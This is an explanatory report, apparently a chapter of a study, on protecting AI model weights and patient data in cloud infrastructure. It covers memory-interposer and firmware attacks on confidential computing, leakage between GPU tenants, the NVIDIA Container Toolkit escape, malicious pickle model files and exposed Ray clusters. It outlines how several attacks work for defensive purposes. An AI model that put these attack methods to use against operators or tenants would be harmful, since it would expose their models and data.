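StackWarp, a flaw found by researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany, affects five generations of AMD processors. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a host could use an undocumented processor setting to disrupt a program inside a protected virtual machine and take control of it. The researchers also recovered a secret signing key. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released most of the fixes in July and October 2025, before the details became public. For especially sensitive work, the researchers also advise operators to turn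 off hyperthreading, which runs two tasks on one processor core.

Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, is more serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, malicious motherboard firmware could stop the processor from setting up the table that records who may access each part of memory, yet SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. The host could then read the protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE number and published firmware updates. Another attack that September, *Mior* (2026), achieved a similar result by diverting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controlled.

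These attacks are troubling because a cloud provider could carry them out remotely on many servers at once. But chip makers can fix the flaws they exploit, and customers can refuse to send keys to processors that lack the fixes. The next group of attacks has no such remedy on existing servers.

### Attacks through the memory socket

Server memory comes in removable modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between a module and its socket, where it can observe or interfere with everything that passes. Since 2025, researchers have used interposers in four attacks on confidential computing:

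| Attack | Memory | Technologies attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Readable enclave data, and a genuine attestation for a virtual machine with a backdoor |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, forged reports, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
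| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | On TDX, readable memory and forged reports |

The equipment for these attacks is cheap. The Hacker News (2025) puts the Battering RAM device at $50. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its parts at $159, excluding assembly and development. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes a setup built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and notes that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

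The attacks also require control of the host's software. A cloud provider already has both that control and access to the memory, which would be difficult for a burglar to get. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes once the equipment is in place. DDRop needs one short visit to install the board, and the attacker can do the rest remotely.

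Newer memory solved the problem only briefly. Keysight (2025) noted that Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX, but TEE.fail attacked both the same month, although it could only observe memory traffic. DDRop can alter memory contents. It runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier DDR5 attack devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

### Why memory encryption does not prevent them

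The memory encryption in these server processors works roughly like this:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Because nothing in the formula changes with time, writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. This is called deterministic encryption. An observer cannot read the data directly, but can recognise a repeated value and may be able to work out what it is.

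TEE.fail exploits this while the processor signs an attestation report. The signing program looks up values in a table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of the secret key. The attack matches ciphertexts to table entries, then observes which entries the program reads. If the program handled a 256-bit key four bits at a time, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 lookups would reveal the whole key. A single signature was enough to recover an Intel attestation key. AMD's newest processors prevent the host's software from viewing the encrypted memory, but a device on the memory wires can still see the ciphertext.

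The formula also allows replay. An old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at its original address, so the processor cannot tell whether it is reading the latest data or last week's. In other words, the encryption provides no "freshness". A stronger design would include a counter that rises with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

An old ciphertext would then fail a check against the current counter. But the counters also need protection. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB of counters. That is far too much to keep inside the processor, so the processor would have to store them in ordinary memory and do extra work on every access to detect tampering.

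Intel's original SGX for PCs protected against replay but could encrypt only up to 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version gave up the stronger encryption to support up to 1 TB. The compromise is understandable because large AI models need that space.

DDRop exploits the missing counter by dropping writes to memory. When Intel's trusted firmware prepares a new page table for a virtual machine, it first clears the memory. The interposer discards the clearing writes, so the table keeps old contents prepared by the attacker, which give the attacker access to any address in the server.

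With TDX's default settings, the researchers could then switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation still looked normal. TDX has a stricter integrity mode that prevents this, but even in that mode the researchers could start their own virtual machine and give it the measurements of a trusted one. A thief could steal a model this way, because the software company would send its model key to the impostor. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

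A few months before DDRop, Asad and Grunseid listed detection of replayed memory among the protections their TDX server provided. They assumed the guarantee held, and a customer reading a supplier's description could easily do the same.

### Why the GPU is affected too

None of the four attacks touched a GPU's memory. But a GPU's confidential mode depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the customer relies on the CPU's attestation to know that this virtual machine exists.

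Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's attestation report and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted the result while running with no TEE. The public key in the CPU report normally prevents this reuse, but the attackers could sign a report containing any key they wanted.

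Blackwell's extra encryption would not help here. The software company would believe it was sending its key to a protected B200, but the provider would receive the key in readable form.

### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but consider them outside the threat model, the list of attacks that a product is designed to resist. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said the new research did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" and referred to the technical paper on SEV-SNP, which lists the excluded attacks. SC Media reports that both companies took the same position after DDRop.

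The replies are consistent with what the companies had already told engineers. Chuang and colleagues cite AMD's 2020 paper and Intel documents as evidence that the makers never promised complete protection from people with physical access. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip.

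But the exclusion removes much of what a customer might expect from the product. Customers usually buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the cloud provider, and the cloud provider owns the building where the memory sockets are. ETSI's specification shows how easily protection against software access can be confused with protection against physical access. It states that even the administrators of the operating system and virtualisation software cannot access the protected environment, which is a fair description of administrators working through software but not of those who can open the machine.

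Chip makers should therefore state the limit as clearly in their product descriptions as they do in their technical papers. Only they can restore freshness in future processors.

### What should a distrustful customer do?

The answer depends on whom the customer distrusts:

- A remote administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password. A TEE is worth its cost here, provided the customer checks attestation and insists on corrected firmware.
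- A technician who can enter the server room. The TEE still helps, but the data centre's locks, cameras and inspections now carry much of the weight.
- The cloud company itself, or a government that can compel it to cooperate. A TEE makes copying the model more laborious and leaves more people who might notice. It cannot be the main protection.

After TEE.fail, some services began checking where a server is. Chuang and colleagues describe how a customer can either demand proof that the hardware is in a recognised cloud data centre or accept only specific processors it knows are in secure locations. Both approaches would stop a stranger who attacks a processor at home and uses its key to pose as a trustworthy server, but not a cloud provider that attacks an approved processor in its own building.

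The data centre should therefore control and record who opens a server, and require two people to be present each time. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant an interposer during shipping, so staff should also inspect memory modules on arrival and after every repair. Since installing the device takes only minutes, seals or sensors that reveal an opened case are more useful than an annual inspection. If the customer distrusts the company and not just its employees, an outside auditor has to check these measures.

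ETSI's specification would not require a provider to do most of these things. It limits access through the platform's physical interfaces to authorised people, but the provider's own technicians are authorised. It does not mention inspecting memory modules. The hospital and the software company would have to put such duties into their contracts.

Better hardware may eventually make keeping a model secret from the operator less dependent on trust. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing and protecting model weights ranked eighth. Such a module would address the physical attacks more directly, but it still has to be designed and built.

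Until then, a software company that cannot accept the risk of its cloud provider copying the weights should not put them on that provider's servers, even in a TEE. It could instead run the model on machines in a building it controls and have the hospital send its scans there. The hospital would then have to trust the physical security of the software company's building, and could ask for a TEE and an independent audit for the same reasons.

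## How do operating systems, drivers and containers keep tenants apart?

The hospital's diagnostic model fills a whole server, so no other customer uses those eight GPUs. But suppose the hospital adds a small model that sorts incoming scans by urgency and needs only a tenth of a GPU. Renting a whole GPU would waste most of it, so the cloud provider offers a share of one that other customers also use. The hospital then depends on the GPU, its driver and the host's operating system to keep those customers from accessing its scans.

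### Four ways to share one accelerator

The simplest way to keep tenants apart on a GPU is time-slicing, in which the GPU runs only one program at a time, switching to the next after a moment. Each program has its own address space, the set of memory addresses it can use. But by default, one program can fill most of the card's memory, and all programs share the same caches.

Small programs leave much of a GPU idle during their turns, so NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several of them at once. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, their address spaces remain separate, so one program cannot simply read another's data. But they share the GPU's L2 cache and memory connection, and *Flex-MIG* (2025) gives this sharing as a reason they can slow each other down.

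Under MPS, one program's error can also stop the others. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, explain that MPS merges all the programs into one context, the GPU's record of their running state. If one program uses an invalid memory address, the GPU can discard the whole context and end every program in it. If a program crashes on GPU 0 and another uses both GPU 0 and GPU 1, everything running under MPS on GPU 1 stops too. A malicious tenant could presumably cause such a crash on purpose.

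Liu and colleagues changed the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that a memory fault ended only the program that caused it. They cite a study of 2.1 million hours of H100 use in which memory faults made up 94% of all GPU faults. They could not contain most other faults, because NVIDIA's closed firmware handles them, so they used a standby program that restored normal speed in 355 milliseconds. NVIDIA's driver version r610 can also contain faults, but only if the operator divides the GPU's processors into fixed shares.

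With virtual GPUs (vGPUs), each customer has a virtual machine with its own copy of the driver, and a manager program on the host divides the physical GPU among the virtual machines. Each virtual machine normally gets a fixed amount of the GPU's memory and takes turns using the GPU's processors.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors, cache banks, memory controllers and paths between them. A provider can give a partition to a container or, through vGPU software, to a virtual machine.

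| Method | Memory | Compute | L2 cache | Fault in one tenant's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Separate addresses, no fixed share | Whole GPU, one program at a time | Shared | Normally ends that program |
| Concurrent processes (MPS) | Separate addresses, optional limit | Shared at the same time, optional limit | Shared | Can end every program on the card |
| vGPU without MIG | Fixed share | Virtual machines take turns | Shared | Normally affects that virtual machine |
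| MIG | Own share and own path to it | Own processors | Own banks | Stays in the partition |

None of these methods helps if the card itself fails and needs a full reset, which stops everyone's work.

### Which methods meet ETSI's conditions?

ETSI wants each tenant to have exclusive use of its allocated resources and to stay within a quota, preferably through hardware rather than by having tenants take turns. An advisory annex adds that an error in one tenant's space should not affect any other tenant's. Of the four methods, only MIG meets all these conditions, though giving each tenant a whole card also does.

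MPS is the furthest from them. An operator can limit how much of the GPU's compute each program uses, but the limit reserves nothing. For *n* programs, NVIDIA suggests overlapping limits:

limit per program = 100% ÷ (0.5 × *n*)

With four programs, each may use 50% of the GPU, or 200% in total. This keeps the GPU busy, but a tenant who expects half of it may get much less. By default, MPS serves only one operating-system user at a time. A special mode removes this restriction, but NVIDIA warns operators to check first that they can safely do without isolation between users. *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, a guide for the container management system Kubernetes, recommends MPS for "cooperating workloads". The hospital could use MPS to run several of its own programs on one card, but should not accept it for sharing a card with other tenants.

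MIG wastes some of a card's capacity because its partitions come in a few fixed sizes. If a card offers 10 GB and 20 GB partitions, a model that needs 12 GB takes the larger one and leaves 8 GB unused. The provider also has to wait for running work to finish before changing the sizes. Weaker isolation methods let a provider fit more customers on each card, so the hospital should ask which method its provider uses.

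### What still leaks between partitions

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) describes a part of NVIDIA's GH200 that MIG does not divide. The GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module, counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves its data into the GPU's own memory. All MIG partitions share one pool of counters and, if the tenants use containers, one driver. One tenant's activity can therefore delay or prevent the movement of another tenant's data, and the other tenant can measure this.

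The researchers used the counters to send 8,500 bits per second from one partition to another, with an error rate of 1.5%. This "covert channel" requires a cooperating program in the victim's partition, such as malware hidden in a software package. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds, but a 16 GB model would take almost six months.

An attacker can also learn about a victim's workload without any program in the victim's partition. The researchers measured delays to identify which language model another tenant was running, with roughly 90% accuracy. When they trained their classifier at one cloud provider and used it at another, its accuracy across 20 models fell to 72%. They also estimated the combined length of a question and its answer to within about five tokens on average. That test used only 20 prompts and one small model that handled a single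 request at a time, so lengths would probably be harder to estimate on a busy service.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The leak is indeed coarse, since a neighbour might find out which model the hospital uses and how much text it produces, but not what a scan shows. The argument about NVLink is weaker, because the researchers did not need a shared link. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) had also measured leakage over the connections between GPUs and found that some crossed between virtual machines on Google Cloud.

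Leaks between MIG partitions are not limited to the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite 2023 work showing that MIG partitions share a cache of memory addresses, and a newer attack, MIGraine, that works even when the partitions belong to separate vGPUs. MIG therefore protects well against crashes and direct reading, but not against a neighbour who watches for patterns. ETSI recommends making it difficult for tenants to infer even each other's existence, but only in its rules for storing and transferring data. Fully preventing the GH200 leak would require NVIDIA to divide the counters in hardware and separate the driver's work for each partition. Until then, a provider can give whole machines to customers with the most sensitive work.

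### Why a container is weaker than a virtual machine

Partitioning the GPU does not separate the customers' programs on the CPU. For that, the provider uses containers or virtual machines.

All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. Their programs open files through that kernel and use the GPU through the same driver. If an attacker finds a flaw in the kernel or the driver, perhaps after breaking into a container through faulty model-serving software, every container on the machine is at risk.

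A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles requests from its programs and can use only the virtual hardware that the host provides. An attacker who takes over this kernel controls one customer's virtual machine but needs another flaw, in the virtualisation software or the hardware, to reach the host. Virtualisation software has had such flaws, but it usually exposes far fewer functions to attackers than a full kernel does.

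### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host connects it to the driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit does this, and many cloud services rely on it. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full administrator rights while preparing a container. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) traces a flaw in the toolkit to its failure to restrict the settings passed to this helper. Some of those settings came from the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. Customers often supply their own images, so a malicious customer could make the helper run their own code on the host.

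According to *NVIDIAScape*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, the danger is greatest at services that run customers' own containers on shared GPU machines. An attacker there could read or change the models and data of every other customer on the machine, unless a TEE protected them. The attack was possible even if the machine was not reachable from the internet. A company that ran only its own containers was also exposed if its staff could be tricked into using a malicious image.

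NVIDIA had to fix the toolkit, and whoever administered each host had to install the new version. On a managed service, that was the cloud provider, and customers could only ask it to update. If the hospital had rented a bare server and installed the toolkit itself, the hospital would have had to install the update.

Wiz's researchers revealed the flaw at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later. Administrators then had only two days to respond before Wiz published the full details, including a working example. At about that time, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's official record.

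The record and Wiz's account both list toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as vulnerable, but they disagree about the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster. The record lists Operator versions up to 25.3.0, while Wiz also includes 25.3.1. Wiz's instructions for a temporary fix cover only versions before 25.3.1, which suggests that the record is right. An administrator can rule out the vulnerability by checking that the toolkit itself is version 1.17.8 or later.

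Wiz had already found another way out of containers through the same toolkit in 2024, CVE-2024-0132. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how it affected the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean, and Wiz reports that such flaws gave its researchers access to sensitive customer data at both. A further flaw, described in Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359*, let a malicious image reach the host's files under the toolkit's default settings.

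Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments, and Techzine's *Critical vulnerability NVIDIAScape threatens AI ecosystem* gives 37% for the 2025 flaw. These figures probably show how common the toolkit is rather than how many customers were in danger, since a company that runs only images it built itself faces much less risk than a public service.

### What virtual machines cost a provider

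Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers, and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. If each customer's containers had run inside that customer's own virtual machine, an attacker using the toolkit flaw would have gained full control only of a virtual machine they were already renting.

Giving each customer a virtual machine takes more memory and labour than using containers. A server with eight GPUs, each divided into seven partitions, can serve 56 customers. Containers would let them share one kernel and one driver, while virtual machines would require 56 of each. If every guest system used 1 GB of memory, together they would take up 56 GB before any model started. Virtual machines also usually take longer to start, which matters to a service that charges by the second and starts a model only when a request arrives.

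Some hardware does not allow virtual machines to share a GPU. The simplest arrangement gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so nobody else can use its spare capacity. Dividing the GPU among several virtual machines requires vGPU software, which NVIDIA does not support on Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that on such systems, a MIG partition in a container is the strongest separation available to customers who share the GPU.

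Ben Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's requests itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. It is a reasonable compromise for a provider that cannot afford a virtual machine for each customer. But the container still uses the host's GPU driver, so a flaw in the driver remains dangerous.

### Limiting what programs and devices can do

ETSI requires platforms to follow the principle of least privilege, giving each user and program only the rights it needs. In its 2023 report, ETSI went further and advised that no process should obtain root permission. That is hard to follow literally, because some program needs extensive rights to connect containers to the GPU. The toolkit flaw suggests a more practical rule, that a program with such rights should check customers' settings before accepting them. ETSI's ban on remote root access would not have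 stopped the attack, since the attacker's code was already running on the machine.

The IOMMU applies a similar limit to devices. When a GPU tries to read or write the host's memory, the IOMMU looks up the address in tables that the operating system maintains and blocks the access if the tables do not allow it. If the provider gives a whole GPU to the hospital's virtual machine, the tables should list only that virtual machine's memory. An attacker who took over the GPU could then damage the hospital's work but not read another customer's.

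Protection is coarser with containers because one driver serves all the tenants on a card. The IOMMU can keep the card from accessing the rest of the host, but it generally cannot distinguish one tenant's requests from another's. It also did not stop GPUBreach, which tampered with data that the card was allowed to write. Some devices store addresses that the IOMMU has approved and later use them directly, which saves time but relies on the device to use only approved addresses.

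Several suppliers have to cooperate for the IOMMU to work. The CPU maker builds it, the server's firmware makes it available, the operating system fills in its tables, and the cloud provider has to leave it on. ETSI's specification does not mention the IOMMU by name.

### Clearing memory and updating drivers

Data can stay in memory after a program ends. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read another's data even when they ran in separate containers. On one AMD card, a program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data for each language model query, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately.

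The GPU's maker is best placed to fix such a leak, because data must be cleared each time the GPU switches programs. When a customer leaves, the cloud provider should also clear the card's main memory and reset the card. ETSI forbids tenants from using each other's allocated resources, but its isolation rules do not require anyone to clear a resource before reallocating it.

Driver updates can be hard to organise. Installing a new driver usually means stopping all work on the GPU, so a provider that uses containers has to interrupt every customer on the machine. With virtual machines, each customer can choose when to update, but a careless customer may never do so. A new driver can also change the measurements in an attestation report. The medical software company then has to add the new values to its accepted list, or its model will not start.

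ETSI's advice on this has become less direct. Its 2023 report had a section on hardening systems that recommended fixing all known high-risk flaws and removing unnecessary software modules. The 2026 specification has no such section. Its checklist, taken from the consumer-device standard, requires "timely" security updates for products that can receive them but doesn't specify a number of days. The attack was published two days after NVIDIA's bulletin, so a provider that updates its hosts once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

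### Watching for unusual behaviour

Even a careful provider will sometimes run software with a flaw that nobody has reported yet. ETSI therefore recommends that the operating system watch for unusual behaviour in important files, processes, containers and accounts, especially privileged ones. An attack through the Container Toolkit could have left signs in all four. The helper program might have started a process it doesn't normally start, a container's code might have touched files outside the container, and an intruder might have changed a system file or created an administrator account to keep access.

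An intruder with root access can turn off monitoring or delete its records. The host should therefore send alerts to another machine immediately, and if a host suddenly stops reporting, the provider should treat that as an alert too.

Activity on the GPU is harder to monitor. Under MPS, NVIDIA's monitoring tools attribute everything the programs do to a single server process, so an administrator may see that the GPU is busy but not who is using it. MIG gives each partition separate performance counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that defences based on those counters are unlikely to detect an attacker in a different partition, and suggest monitoring all partitions together from the host.

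Virtual machines also hide activity from the provider. The provider can see every process on a host that runs containers, but with virtual machines it sees mainly how much memory, network and computing time each one uses. The customer has to watch the files, processes and accounts inside. If the hospital chooses virtual machines for their stronger isolation, it needs to monitor them itself or find a supplier that will.

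## What should makers of machine-learning frameworks secure?

Isolation between tenants does not protect the hospital from flaws in the software it runs itself. A machine-learning framework opens model files, receives queries and, if a model needs several machines, passes work between them. Researchers have found serious flaws in all three functions. An attacker who exploits one gets the framework's permissions, which on the hospital's server include access to the weights and the patients' scans. A TEE offers little protection against this, because the framework runs inside it.

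### Why can opening a model file run a program?

Developers write most AI software in Python, which has a built-in format for saving data called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Python follows the instructions in order, finding a function by name, calling it with the values it needs and keeping the result. In a normal model file, the function turns stored numbers into a table of weights. But a malicious file can make Python call almost any function on the machine, including one that deletes files or starts another program. The function runs while the file is loading, before anyone has sent the model a query.

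*BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, describes an intern at the technology company ByteDance who attacked training on a large cluster, partly by hiding code in checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a model that training software saves during training. A company therefore cannot assume that its own files are safe. The integrity check that ETSI recommends would catch a file altered after publication, but not one that was malicious from the start.

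A safer format holds only numbers and a description of them. A file in the safetensors format begins with the length of its header. The header lists each table of weights with its name, shape, type of number and position in the file, and the numbers follow. The loader copies them into memory without looking up any function. It can also check that the sizes agree:

end position − start position = number of values × bytes per value

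A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each takes up 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can reject a file in which the table is any other size.

PyTorch's *Security Policy* ranks safetensors as the safest model format, but also the most restricted. It cannot store the code that does the model's calculations, though PyTorch recommends distributing that code separately from the weights anyway.

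The Python code that comes with many models in their online repositories can be dangerous too. The model-serving program vLLM has a setting that blocks this code, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that vLLM ran it anyway for two models, NemotronVL and KimiK25, because the permissive setting was hardcoded in vLLM's files for them. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* attributes this to an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws.

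Another of vLLM's checks used Python's "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. An attacker could run code on a server in that mode by publishing a malicious model, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. A hospital that insists on safetensors should therefore also ask whether a model comes with its own code.

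### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch cannot easily abandon pickle, because people have been saving models in it for years. Its developers instead limited what a pickle file can do. Their restricted loader imports nothing and calls only functions on an allowlist. The list includes the functions that rebuild tables of weights and a few simple containers, according to comments in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the PyTorch file that contains the loader.

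Restricted loading was optional at first. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and made the restricted loader the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. In its release notes, PyTorch called this an important security improvement.

The new default broke some old code. Files containing only a model's numbers load as before, and PyTorch recommends saving models that way. But files containing a whole model object now fail to load, and some other kinds of data load only if the user adds their type to the allowlist. The error message explains how to do this, so a hurried user may approve whatever type a malicious file contains.

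Some developers turn the protection off. For example, vviitani-amd proposed switching another project's loading calls back to unrestricted pickle so that its old code would keep working. *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, from Microsoft's ONNX Runtime project, instead turns the protection on, but it returns to the old behaviour on versions of PyTorch too old to have the restricted option.

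The restricted loader also had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which the project's advisory, GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), rates critical. Ji'an Zhou, who found it, showed that a malicious file could run code even when the user had chosen restricted loading. Zhou noted that PyTorch's documentation described this choice as safe, so users who had followed its advice were also at risk. The loader apparently passed files in one older format to a second loader, which did not apply the allowlist.

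All versions before 2.6.0 had the flaw. The project published the advisory in April 2025, so anyone who had installed 2.6.0 in January already had the fix.

In January 2026, the project disclosed a second flaw that Zhou had found in the restricted loader. According to GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not properly check whether a file contained the amount of data it declared. It also allowed some instructions to act on the wrong kind of object. A malicious file could corrupt memory and perhaps run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed this, but users of packaged software can wait much longer. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable.

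The restriction helps despite these flaws, because an attacker now has to find a mistake in the loader, whereas an ordinary pickle file was once enough. But the restricted loader still interprets instructions, which leaves more room for mistakes than copying numbers does.

The restriction also does not cover every way of loading a model. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, March 2026) reported that PyTorch's loader for its newer .pt2 format could fall back to unrestricted pickle, and that users had no setting to prevent this. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* records that the PyTorch project had not yet responded.

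Scanning model files for suspicious instructions is not reliable protection on its own. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported three critical flaws in Picklescan, an open-source scanner, that could let malicious models through.

### Software that trusts its network

When a model runs on several servers, programs on those servers constantly exchange data and instructions. For speed, PyTorch's functions for this exchange have no login or encryption. They accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work they receive. PyTorch warns that anyone who can reach these functions over the network can therefore run code, and says they are for internal networks only. It does not consider this a vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* covers a similar dispute, over a PyTorch function that ran code sent from another machine. Several parties objected that the function was meant to do this.

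Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster, is an example of what can happen when users ignore such warnings. It accepts jobs over the network, and for years it had no built-in way to check who had sent them. The National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2023-48022* lists the missing check as a disputed vulnerability.

Anyscale, which originally developed Ray, defended the framework's lack of a login in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run code, so a bug that lets them do so gives them no additional power. Access therefore has to be restricted outside the cluster, in the network. Anyscale also feared that users would put too much trust in a login that did not fully protect them, but it accepted that one could be useful as an extra layer and promised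 to add it.

This argument is consistent, but it works only if users keep their clusters off open networks, and many did not. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, compared with a few thousand when the researchers' company, Oligo Security, first reported attacks in March 2024. Oligo sells protection against such attacks. Some of the servers were decoys meant to attract attackers, and the researchers did not establish how many of the others were compromised. The size of the increase is also unclear, since a caption in the same article describes it as only tenfold.

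Intruders submitted jobs through Ray's open interface and used its scheduling to reach every machine in a cluster. They mined cryptocurrency and searched for cloud passwords. To avoid notice, they used only about 60% of the processors. On one cluster of NVIDIA A100s, programs occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity, which Lumelsky and Elbaz took as a sign of a hidden miner.

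Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025. When it is on, every machine and user must present the same secret token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described the feature as opt-out, but VulnCheck found that it was off by default.

The default briefly had its own CVE number. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE programme withdrew the number because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because the entry overlapped with the older one. The withdrawal is a weak reason for a cloud provider to be less careful, since an exposed cluster was in the same danger with or without the number.

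Ray's developers have since changed the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for local clusters, and from version 2.61 Ray requires a token for every cluster unless the operator opts out. A login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs through an open dashboard, though Anyscale was right that it has limits. One token covers the whole cluster, never expires, and crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption.

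Attackers can sometimes reach a private network too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes a weakness in Ray up to version 2.53.0. If someone on the same network as Ray's dashboard opened a malicious web page, the page could use their browser to delete jobs or shut down a model service.

Operators can also follow the instructions and still be exposed. vLLM's *Security* warns that traffic between its servers is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. Operators could give vLLM a private address for one of its connections, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that PyTorch by default listened on all the machine's network interfaces anyway. Users of either project could not easily have seen this from the settings. A framework maker should therefore test its software together with the projects it depends on, including the defaults it inherits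 from them.

### The same mistake in six projects

In 2024 Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building AI applications, received pickled data from other machines without checking who had sent it. Anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. The researchers then found nearly identical code in five other projects. All six passed messages between programs with the ZeroMQ library and used a function that unpickles each message on arrival.

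Developers had copied some of this code directly. Oligo Security notes that the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. If projects share a library, each can get a fix by updating it. With copied code, somebody has to find every copy and repair it separately. The projects' responses by November 2025 were very different:

| Project | Response |
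|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No fix |

Meta's and Modular's fixes are the strongest because they remove the instructions from the messages. NVIDIA's check uses an HMAC, a value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key:

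tag = HMAC(secret key, message)

The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. This blocks messages from anyone without the key. But if the receiver still unpickles the messages it accepts, an intruder on one server can use that server's key to attack the others.

Oligo counts vLLM's flaw as fixed, but in OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, the project says it chose not to repair the old engine because the repair would have been "fairly invasive" and the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. New users are safe from this flaw, but anyone who still runs the old engine across several machines has to rely on a secure network.

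Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developers of pyzmq, the library that connects Python programs to ZeroMQ, have also addressed the issue. A change to pyzmq can reach more projects than a fix in any one framework.

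### What can a framework maker do?

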